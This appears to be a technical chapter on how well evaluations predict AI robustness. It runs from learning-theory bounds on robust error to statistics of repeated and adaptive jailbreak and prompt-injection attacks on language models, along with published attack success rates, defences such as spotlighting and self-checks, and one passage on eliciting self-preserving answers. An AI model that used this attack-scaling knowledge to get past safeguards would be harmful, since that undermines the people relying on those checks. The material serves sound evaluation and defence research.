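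In their 2018 experiments, a CIFAR-10 model trained on attacked pictures fitted those pictures almost perfectly, but it got only 47% of attacked test pictures right, compared with about 87% of ordinary ones. The additional examples don't all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into ordinary error and instability under small changes. A learner can reduce the instability with unlabelled inputs, since checking whether an answer changes doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

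*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that any class with finite VC dimension can be learned robustly, but that the learner may have to output a rule from outside the class. For example, each of many emails might have its own set of permitted alterations. Every rule in the class sorts the original emails correctly, but each misclassifies some altered emails, and no two rules misclassify the same one. One rule makes no errors on altered versions of the emails that actually occur. A learner with too few examples can't identify that rule, because most of the other rules' errors are on altered versions of emails it hasn't seen. Yet a majority vote of any three rules is always right, since at most one of them is wrong on any input. By combining such classes, Montasser and colleagues construct one with VC dimension at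 most 1 that can't be learned robustly if the learner must pick a rule from the class, however many examples it has.

Their general learner also takes a majority vote. It trains rules on small subsets of the data and combines them so that the majority is right on every permitted alteration of every training example. If some rule in the class has no robust error, then after $n$ examples the learner's robust error is at most of order

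$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}\cdot\mathrm{VC}^*}{n},$$

ignoring logarithms. Here $\mathrm{VC}^*$ is the VC dimension when rules and inputs swap roles. It is always below $2^{\mathrm{VC}+1}$, and for linear classifiers it is roughly proportional to $\mathrm{VC}$. For a linear classifier with 10,000 weights, the bound asks for about $10^{10}$ examples to reach 1% robust error, up to constants, compared with about $10^6$ for 1% ordinary error.

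This bound doesn't depend on the Littlestone dimension. For real-valued spam cut-offs, both $\mathrm{VC}$ and $\mathrm{VC}^*$ are 1, so the robust error falls roughly like $1/n$, even though this class is unlearnable in the regret game.

### Whether the second gap gives a better bound

When a learner comes with a guarantee on robust error, that guarantee limits how far an i.i.d. evaluation can overstate the robustness of the model it produces, because both the guarantee and the overstatement concern a finished model and an attacker who alters its inputs. If the robust error is at most 1%, the overstatement is at most 1% too. This limit comes from the robust rate alone, and subtracting the ordinary rate does not help.

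But the guarantee doesn't extend to models trained in other ways, even if they come from the same class and the same data. Suppose valid emails have scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, spam has scores spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, both are equally common, and an attacker can shift any score by 0.1 without changing what the email is. A learner that puts its cut-off halfway between the highest valid score and the lowest spam score in its sample soon has almost no robust error. The earlier learner, which puts its cut-off at the lowest spam score, also sorts nearly all ordinary mail correctly, but an attacker can get any spam scoring below 0.7 past it, which is 12.5% of all email. With more data, the lowest achievable ordinary and robust errors both approach zero, and so does the gap between them, but ordinary test accuracy still overstates this filter's robustness by about 12.5 percentage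 points. So the second gap, like the first, doesn't bound how far an i.i.d. evaluation overstates the robustness of an arbitrary frozen model.

An evaluator who has chosen a limit on the attacker's changes doesn't need learning rates. The robust error is a probability over random draws, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it just as it does to $p$. The evaluator only has to determine, for each test input, whether any permitted change causes a failure. For a linear classifier and a limit of $\varepsilon$ per coordinate, this means checking whether the score is farther from zero than $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For neural networks, Ford and colleagues note that an exact check requires solving an NP-hard problem for every test input. In practice evaluators run attacks instead, and the share of successful attacks estimates only a lower bound on the robust error.

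### Budgets for prompts

Limiting an attacker to small changes makes sense when an altered picture has to look like the original. It makes less sense for prompts, because the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether the model should still answer in the same way. Replacing "before" with "after" in a question about medicine can change the right answer, while translating a request can change every word and keep the meaning. Someone who types a jailbreak into a chatbot also has no original prompt to stay close to.

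The concentration result is of little use for short texts. If a model fails on 1% of 50-word prompts, the inequality for independent parts guarantees that an attacker can cause failures on half of them only when the attacker can change 17 words, a third of the prompt. For 5,000-word texts, the guarantee requires 163 changes, or about 3% of the words. Both figures assume that words are independent of each other, which is far from true of ordinary language.

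A budget makes more sense when an attacker controls a small part of a text that someone else wrote. Suppose a model summarises web pages, and an attacker can insert up to 20 tokens into a page to try to make the model follow hidden instructions. The starting pages may well resemble a random sample, and the robust error is the share of pages for which some insertion works. An evaluator could sample pages and attack each one. But there are far too many possible 20-token insertions to try all of them, so failing to find one that works doesn't show that the page is safe.

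## Attackers who make many independent attempts

Attackers don't have to search cleverly if they can keep trying. Since a language model's answers vary, software can simply repeat a request thousands of times. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 1\%$, 100 attempts succeed 63% of the time. A test that made only one attempt would put the risk at 1%.

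Evaluators usually test a list of goals, such as 159 harmful requests. The attack success rate after $N$ attempts, written ASR@$N$, is the share of those goals that the attack achieves at least once in $N$ attempts. Putting the average one-attempt rate into the formula above forecasts ASR@$N$ correctly only if every goal is equally hard.

### The same average with different risks

Suppose attempts always succeed on 1% of the goals and never on the rest. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but making 100 attempts at each goal achieves no more goals than making one.

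Most real lists of goals lie somewhere between these extremes. A common model for their success rates is the Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Beta(0.1, 9.9) also has a mean of 1%, but half of the goals have a success rate below 0.007% per attempt, while a few are very easy.

| Attempts per goal | Every goal at 1% | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% of goals always fall, the rest never |
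|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 37% | 1% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 1% |

For a given average, equal risks are the worst case for the defender. If $\theta$ is the success rate on a particular goal, that goal survives $N$ attempts with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. This is a convex function of $\theta$, so by Jensen's inequality its average over the goals is at least its value at the average $p$. It follows that

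$$p \;\le\; \text{ASR@}N \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^N \;\le\; Np.$$

So a random test limits the overstatement for attackers who only make more attempts of the kind it sampled. The last expression is the $p/\sigma$ bound again, with $\sigma = 1/N$. It doesn't require a learning rate or hypothesis class, but getting a low limit still takes many tests.

If the evaluator made $n$ attempts per goal, the same argument gives a tighter limit for any larger $N$:

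$$\text{ASR@}N \le 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)^{N/n}.$$

These limits hold however the risk is spread over the goals, but they can be very loose. If the average success rate across goals is 1% per attempt, the average chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could be anywhere from 1% to 63%. A more precise forecast requires an estimate of how the risk is spread.

### Estimating the spread

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER that does this. They assume that success rates vary across goals according to a Beta distribution. Averaging $(1-\theta)^N$ over that distribution gives the share of goals that survive $N$ attempts:

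$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx cN^{-\alpha}, \qquad c = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The approximation is accurate for large $N$, so the surviving share is then roughly a power law in $N$.

The power law comes from the hardest goals. After $N$ attempts, an attacker has reached most goals whose success rate is well above $1/N$ and few of those whose rate is far below it. Under a Beta distribution, the share of goals below $1/N$ is roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. A small $\alpha$ therefore means many goals are nearly impossible and success grows slowly. Halving the number of unreached goals takes about a thousand times as many attempts when $\alpha = 0.1$ and four times as many when $\alpha = 0.5$.

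To estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the evaluator makes $n$ attempts on each goal and counts the successes. Feng and colleagues choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the whole set of counts most likely, which allows for goals that are vulnerable but have had no successes yet. For example, a goal with a true success rate of 0.1% shows no successes in 100 attempts 90% of the time, but 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success 63% of the time. A forecast that treated the observed rate of zero as the true rate would predict no successes in any number of attempts.

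Their most accurate forecast in most settings also uses the measured ASR@$n$ as an anchor. Dividing the power law at $N$ by the power law at $n$ removes the constant $c$:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, if 100 attempts reach 60% of the goals and $\alpha = 0.3$, 1,000 attempts should halve the unreached 40%, reaching 80% in total.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They combined three automated attacks, two models (Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges that decide whether an answer is harmful. For each of the 12 combinations, they used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate after 1,000. SABER's forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and by about 6 points at most, while the naive forecasts were off by 12.04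 points on average. In one combination, the true rate was 75.2%, SABER's forecast was 74.3% and the naive forecast was 63.4%.

The forecasting method needs fairly little data. When Feng and colleagues used only 80 of the 159 requests, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 requests it was 2.9 points. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, ten attempts per request were enough to forecast a success rate of 93.1% after 50 attempts, and the actual rate was 93.3%.

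The forecasts matter for choosing between attacks or models, because the ranking can change with the number of attempts, $N$. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the ADV-LLM attack had a higher success rate on a single attempt than another attack did. The other attack overtook it by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. A developer who ranked the two by single-attempt success would prioritize defending against the attack that is weaker over many attempts.

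Evaluators can also invert the formula to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. Using 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues estimated that one attack on the Llama model would need 466 attempts to reach 95% of the goals, and it needed 484. For another attack on the same model, they estimated 382 attempts and it needed 320.

The fitted $\alpha$ depends on the attack, the goals and the judge as well as on the model, so it cannot be calculated from the model's hypothesis class and training set size alone. It has to be estimated again if attackers turn to other goals.

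### Whether the power law holds

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that no single exponent describes the curve. The exponent at a given $N$ measures how quickly the surviving share shrinks there. Under SABER's Beta model, the exponent rises and then levels off at $\alpha$. In Biroli's measurements, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

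Biroli's explanation is that success rates are closer to log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Extremely hard goals are then rarer than a Beta distribution implies, and the exponent grows roughly like $\log N$. If this is right, SABER's forecasts will be too low when $N$ is large enough, and evaluators who rely on them will overestimate the model's robustness. Feng and colleagues' forecasts for 1,000 attempts also tended to be too low, with nine of the 12 too low, two too high and one exact.

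Biroli compared the log-normal and Beta models by fitting both to data with up to 100 attempts on each of 400 harmful prompts, then forecasting the surviving share at up to 10,000 attempts. On two small open Qwen models, the log-normal forecast was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta forecast was off by a factor of 1.7 on one and almost 2 on the other.

These errors look much smaller in percentage points. If 2% of goals survive and the forecast is 4%, the predicted attack success rate is 96% instead of 98%. On the smaller Qwen model, the two forecasts were equally good up to about 300 attempts, by which point less than 0.1% of prompts were expected to survive. So SABER can be accurate to within a couple of points even if its power law is wrong. Biroli's correction matters more to a developer who wants to know how many goals will survive a very long attack.

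The main judge in Biroli's experiments was also unreliable. In a blind check on the smaller model, people judged only 14% of the answers it flagged to be harmful. But the log-normal forecast also beat the Beta forecast with a stricter judge, whose verdicts people agreed with 79% of the time.

Another problem is that any finite list has a hardest goal, and once the attacker has reached nearly all the others, the surviving share depends on that goal alone. If its success rate is $\theta$, the share shrinks like $(1-\theta)^N$, which is exponential and so eventually faster than any power law. Other researchers had reported a switch to exponential growth in attack success, and Biroli finds that the length of the list could explain it. In Biroli's data, the switch came later when the list was longer. A forecast that an attack will soon reach every goal may therefore only reflect a lack of hard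 goals on the list.

Neither paper tested a model that resisted most attacks. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 attempts reached at least 72% of the goals in every combination, and Biroli deliberately set the attack strength so that typical success rates were 1% to 5% per attempt. It's unclear how well either curve would work for a model that attackers almost never break, because there would be few successes to fit.

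### The most dangerous of many queries

A developer may also worry about a single bad query among many different ones. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst query's elicitation probability when the model receives far more queries than the developer tested.

A pass-or-fail test barely distinguishes a query that fails once in a thousand tries from one that fails once in a billion, because both will almost certainly pass. Jones and colleagues mostly measure the probability that the model gives one specific harmful answer, which they calculate directly from the probabilities it assigns to each token. This lets them detect a one-in-a-million risk without sampling a million answers.

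Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. With 1,000 test queries, the evaluator can estimate $Q(100)$ and, less precisely, $Q(1{,}000)$, but needs a forecast for $Q(100{,}000)$. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $q$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln q)$. They assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three shapes that extreme value theory allows for the largest values in a big sample. The score of the worst query then rises in a straight line with $\ln n$, which is the same as

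$$-\ln Q(n) = Cn^{-b}$$

for some constants $C$ and $b$. They estimate the line from only the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose the worst 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities above 0.034%, and the worst 0.1% have probabilities above 0.25%. Then $-\ln Q$ falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6, as $n$ rises from 100 to 1,000. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, it will be 4.5 at 10,000 queries and about 3.4 at 100,000, so the forecast risk of the worst query is 1.1% at 10,000 queries and 3.4% at 100,000.

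Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, on two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base models. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They report 86% for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, which is one of the more favourable settings.

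The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. Many of these misses involved extremely small probabilities, and the average absolute error in the probability was below 0.02. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten raised the share of forecasts that were too low from 34% to 72%.

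A harmful answer can become likely over many queries even if each query is unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk by simulating a deployment in which the model answers each query once. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

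Measuring one specific answer misses every other way of giving the same information, so a smaller test counted any answer containing a key piece of that information. It used 100 to 500 sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method doesn't require an attacker. Jones and colleagues also generated 100,000 sets of instructions that a business might give a model, and measured how likely each was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 when no set of instructions in the test had raised the probability above 0.5. Developers care more about the second case, because the test has not yet shown a problem.

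With only ten data points, a different random sample of test queries can change the forecast considerably. The test may also be too small to include the kind of query that causes the worst failures, in which case the line has the wrong slope.

### Published results by number of attempts

Some developers' system cards, which describe a model's test results, now include attackers' success rates after several attempts. Anthropic's figures mostly concern prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads during a task.

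The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100, from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. If every goal had been equally easy to attack, ten independent attempts would have succeeded on 38% of the goals and 100 attempts on 99%.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives more recent figures for both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. The table compares them with what we would expect if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success. Except for the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures are for models without additional safeguards. In the last four rows, the models could reason before answering.

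| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Forecast if risks were equal | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |
| Opus 5, browser use | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% (11 of 129) |
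| Opus 4.8, browser use | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% (81 of 129) |

The computer-use result shows that risk can vary widely between scenarios. A rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all in the same scenario. Attacks therefore succeeded in about 7.5% of the 200 attempts on that scenario, and in none of the 200 attempts on each of the other 13. With so few scenarios, the overall rate is also imprecise. If the 14 were a random sample of possible scenarios, finding one vulnerable scenario would be compatible with a true share of vulnerable scenarios of up to about a third.

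In the coding test, the ranking again depends on whether the evaluator counts attempts or scenarios. Claude Mythos 5 failed on 0.45% of attempts and in 8 of 40 scenarios. With an added safeguard that checks incoming text for injections, it failed on 0.41% of attempts but in 11 scenarios. A difference of only three scenarios may be due to chance.

A forecast from such figures can be wrong even with an estimate of the spread. For Opus 4.5, the Beta distribution that matches the results after one and ten attempts has $\alpha \approx 1.15$ and $\beta \approx 23$. It implies a success rate of 85% after 100 attempts, but the reported rate was 63%. A much cruder model fits better, in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the goals and no chance on the rest. It gives success rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% after one, ten and 100 attempts.

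The two approaches also give different predictions for 1,000 attempts. In the cruder model, that many attempts would still reach only 63% of the goals, while extending the power law from the results at ten and 100 attempts gives 79%. Three published numbers aren't enough to decide between them, but counts of successes for each goal could help by showing whether the unreached goals had come close to being reached.

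Low success rates are even harder to extrapolate. For Opus 5, the rounded figures of 0.2% and 2.0% are compatible with Beta forecasts from about 5% to 12% for 150 attempts. Another decimal place in the card would remove most of this uncertainty, but it would not show whether a Beta distribution is right.

### What counts as an attempt

The numbers in different rows of the table are not comparable, because an attempt means something different in each test. According to Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark uses only attacks that people wrote during a public competition and that worked on several models. An attempt in this benchmark is therefore one attack from a fixed, unusually strong collection, and nobody revises it after seeing how Opus 4.5 responds.

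The newer benchmark in the Opus 5 card works similarly, with 1,130 selected attacks across 28 scenarios, or about 40 per scenario. A forecast for 150 attempts would therefore apply to a larger collection of attacks that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic also warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable with the others, because the competition that produced the attacks included that model.

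The coding test uses an automated attacker that had trained against the same 40 scenarios on earlier models. In the computer-use test, the attacker trains directly on the test scenarios. The browser test uses attacks by professional testers, in scenarios Anthropic selected so that the model always sees the injected text. Real attackers usually don't know the exact task in advance, so their success rates may be lower than those measured in these tests.

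Results on the same benchmark can differ greatly from one system card to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports an attack success rate of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts, compared with the 63.0% reported earlier. Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors, and the newer figure excludes attacks in which the user is the attacker. Someone who compared the two numbers without reading the notes might think the model had become almost four times as robust.

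### When attempts are not independent

All the forecasts in this section assume that later attempts resemble earlier ones. They can be too high if the provider detects and bans attackers. Suppose each attempt carries a 1% chance of a permanent ban. An attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt still succeeds about half the time before being banned. With a success rate of 0.01%, the attacker succeeds only about 1% of the time, although unlimited attempts would eventually have worked. Detection therefore reduces an attacker's chance of success much more for hard goals than for easy ones, provided that banned attackers can't open new accounts.

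An attacker who learns from failed attempts can do far better than the forecasts imply, as the spammer who used bisection did. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers don't adapt, and Biroli excludes attacks that improve from one attempt to the next.

Changing the attacker can also make earlier results irrelevant. In the computer-use test for Opus 4.5, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts per scenario when the model could reason before answering. The test's other percentages are consistent with 14 scenarios, which would mean about 2,800 failed attempts. If those attempts had been independent random draws, the evaluator could have been 95% confident that 200 more of the same kind would succeed in at most 19% of scenarios. For the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic retested Opus 4.5 with a stronger version of the attacker, which succeeded on 28.0% of single attempts and, within 200 attempts,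 in 78.6% of scenarios.

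## What measurements on language models show

Like Anthropic's retest of Opus 4.5, several studies from 2026 test the same systems with weaker and stronger attacks. They first run a static test set, whose inputs are fixed before anyone examines the system, and then an adaptive attacker, who chooses each new input based on the system's earlier responses.

### The same systems under both tests

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) reports one of the most controlled comparisons of static and adaptive attacks. It tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. In the static test, each model received one fixed prompt per request. In the adaptive test, another language model wrote the prompts and had up to ten attempts per request.

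They ran both tests without a defence and with three defences that don't change the model's weights. The self-reminder adds a note about safety to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the user's message as data. The layered defence combines the two and also has the model check its answer before releasing it.

| Model and defence | Static, one attempt | Adaptive, ten attempts | Limit for ten independent attempts |
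|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 98% |
| Qwen, self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 93% |
| Qwen, spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 90% |
| Qwen, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 64% |
| Llama, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 91% |
| Llama, self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 57% |
| Llama, spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 52% |
| Llama, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 34% |

The last column shows the success rate expected from ten independent attempts, $1-(1-p)^{10}$, where $p$ is the static rate. Every adaptive result is below this value, so retrying alone could account for the whole increase over the static rate. The comparison is rough because the attacker writes its own prompts instead of drawing from the static list, but the success rates of its first attempts were within 7 points of the static rates.

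A control experiment on Qwen also suggests that much of the adaptive attacker's advantage comes from retrying. On a random sample of 100 of the requests, static prompts succeeded 33 times without a defence and 11 times against the layered defence. The adaptive attacker succeeded 72 and 48 times. An attacker that learned only that each attempt had failed, and never saw the model's replies, still succeeded 70 and 41 times. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar result for attacks that must also get past a monitor, where several rounds of revision worked no better than repeating the first round.

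Scoring errors may explain part of the rise, because the adaptive attacker gets ten chances to have a harmless answer wrongly scored as a success, and the static test gets only one. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers, ten attempts would produce a false success on up to 18% of requests. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that errors by their automated judge don't affect comparisons, because the same judge scores every condition. That is reasonable for comparing two defences that face the same number of attempts, but not for comparing the adaptive attack with the static test. Such errors can be large. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for phrases of refusal, 50% under a stricter automated judge, and 42% in an informal manual review.

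In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an undefended model and seven published defences against prompt injection. They recorded the success rates of the most effective static attack and the most effective adaptive attack on each. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 11.5 points. Some defences that had done well in the static test failed in up to 50% of adaptive cases.

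The static rate is averaged over 420 cases, and the adaptive rate over 40 that He and colleagues call a vulnerable subset, chosen separately for each model to save computation. If those 40 cases were easier to attack than the rest, their selection explains part of the rise. With so few cases, each defence's adaptive rate is also uncertain by about 15 percentage points in either direction. He and colleagues present their result as extending a 2025 finding by Nasr and colleagues that adaptive attacks can invalidate static evaluations of jailbreak defences.

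In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested two larger commercial models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, on 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. Altering each request in six fixed ways gave 46,956 static attempts per model, of which 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Fable 5 (0.04%). An automated search that revised its prompts succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

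The static percentages are shares of attempts and the search percentages are shares of requests, which exaggerates the contrast. Even if every static success involved a different request, static attacks succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. The adaptive search therefore succeeded on at least eight times as many requests for Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as many for Fable 5.

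Adaptation made much less difference for Fable 5.1, which Franco tested some months later, than for Fable 5. Against Fable 5.1, a single rewording, written without any feedback from the model, succeeded on 7.6% of requests, compared with 8.8% for the search. Against Fable 5, the figures were 0.4% and 5.0%. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may partly explain the change.

### A public competition and expert time

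Automated attackers may miss attacks that people would find. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the model take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hide this from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

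The models differed less in how many scenarios had at least one successful attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus 4.5 in 13. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

These rates are hard to translate into risk. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, while real attackers often lack this information. Participants also chose how to divide their effort among models and scenarios, although the models' names were hidden.

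Another measure of robustness is how long experts need to break a system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute looked for a universal jailbreak for each, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. Finding one took ten minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

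How far i.i.d. evaluations overstate a frozen system's robustness depends on the attacker's budget, measured here in expert time. An expert with one hour would probably have broken the first system but not the second, and with a full working day could have broken both.

More recent figures are similar. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The research organisation FAR.AI measures cost instead of time. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken under the same test conditions.

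### How far these differences measure the overstatement

Measuring the overstatement requires an i.i.d. failure rate, but none of the static sets above is a random sample of what people send to a model. HarmBench, for example, is a list of harmful requests that researchers compiled, so Qwen's 34% failure rate on it is weak evidence of how often Qwen fails in ordinary use.

The choice of list can matter more than the choice of defence. Bayoumi and colleagues also tried two other public lists, but set them aside because the undefended models gave harmful answers only 0.7% and 2.2% of the time, which left almost nothing for a defence to improve. A developer who reported one of those scores would make the same models look at least ten times safer than they look on HarmBench.

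Subtracting the static failure rate from the adaptive one gives too small an estimate of the overstatement if static prompts cause more failures than ordinary inputs do. Suppose Qwen with the layered defence fails on 0.1% of ordinary inputs. If an adaptive attacker succeeds 45.0% of the time, the overstatement is 44.9 points, while the estimate is 35.3. A better attacker would increase the overstatement further. But false alarms and the selection of vulnerable cases make the estimate too large.

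The difference can even be negative. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and ran them as a fixed set against all 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45% of the fixed set and 8.5% of attempts in the competition, while Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% and 0.5%, respectively. Every attack in the fixed set had already worked on at least one model, whereas the competition's rates include failed attempts.

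These studies show that static scores can greatly overstate robustness to attackers, but they give only rough estimates of how much. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, warn that static security benchmarks quickly go out of date because attacks and defences both keep changing. They plan to repeat the competition with new scenarios.

### What predicts the difference

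Static scores partly predict adaptive ones. Across the eight model-defence combinations that Bayoumi and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between static and adaptive success was 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. The fixed set from the competition also mostly preserved the order of the models.

But static scores predict the size of the adaptive failure rate much less well. The layered defence on Qwen failed 9.7% of the time in the static test and 45.0% under adaptive attack, while the self-reminder on Llama went from 8.0% to 16.3%. Defences with similar static scores can also change order under adaptive attack. On Llama, spotlighting did slightly better than the self-reminder in the static test, but the adaptive attacker defeated it almost twice as often.

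The usefulness of a static set also depends on which models its attacks were developed against. In the competition, attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model can therefore score almost perfectly on a static set built by attacking weak models, but that score doesn't measure how well it would resist attacks designed for it.

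The strength of the adaptive attacker matters at least as much. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that against a defence called Meta-SecAlign, a static set of attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time, a simple adaptive attack 5.5%, and an attacker model trained against the defence 94.0%. Against SecOPD's own defence, the rates were 1.3%, 0.2% and 9.0%. An evaluator who compared the static set with only the simple adaptive attack would have concluded that static tests understate the robustness of both defences.

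Attack success also depends on the type of defence. On Qwen, combining two kinds of added instructions lowered the success rate of static attacks only from 20.3% to 18.3%, while having the model check its own answers lowered it further to 9.7%. The check worked less well against the adaptive attacker on Qwen than on Llama, presumably because it depends on the model's ability to recognise harmful text. With the layered defence, Qwen also refused 19.6% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 9.6% without a defence.

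He and colleagues trained their own defence on a deliberately varied collection of generated attacks. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it less than 10% of the time, with average success rates of 2.9% and 3.8% on the two models. However, He and colleagues ran these tests themselves, and several defences that failed in their study had also looked strong in earlier tests.

Safeguards outside the model can also help. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 failed in 11 of the 129 browser scenarios without the safeguards in Anthropic's own products, and in none with them. If the scenarios were a random sample, zero failures would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios.

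A model's general ability is a poor predictor of its robustness to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between scores on a difficult science test and attack success. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, absent or weakly positive. The UK AI Security Institute, using data from an earlier competition, found that capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). It attributes most of the variation to developers' effort on safeguards.

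Newer models aren't always more robust. The two kinds of attack that Franco ran against all three Anthropic models succeeded 5.8% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 under adaptive search mostly because it returned no answer to 44% of prompts across both kinds of attack. Among prompts that received an answer, the search succeeded about 10% of the time against each of these two models.

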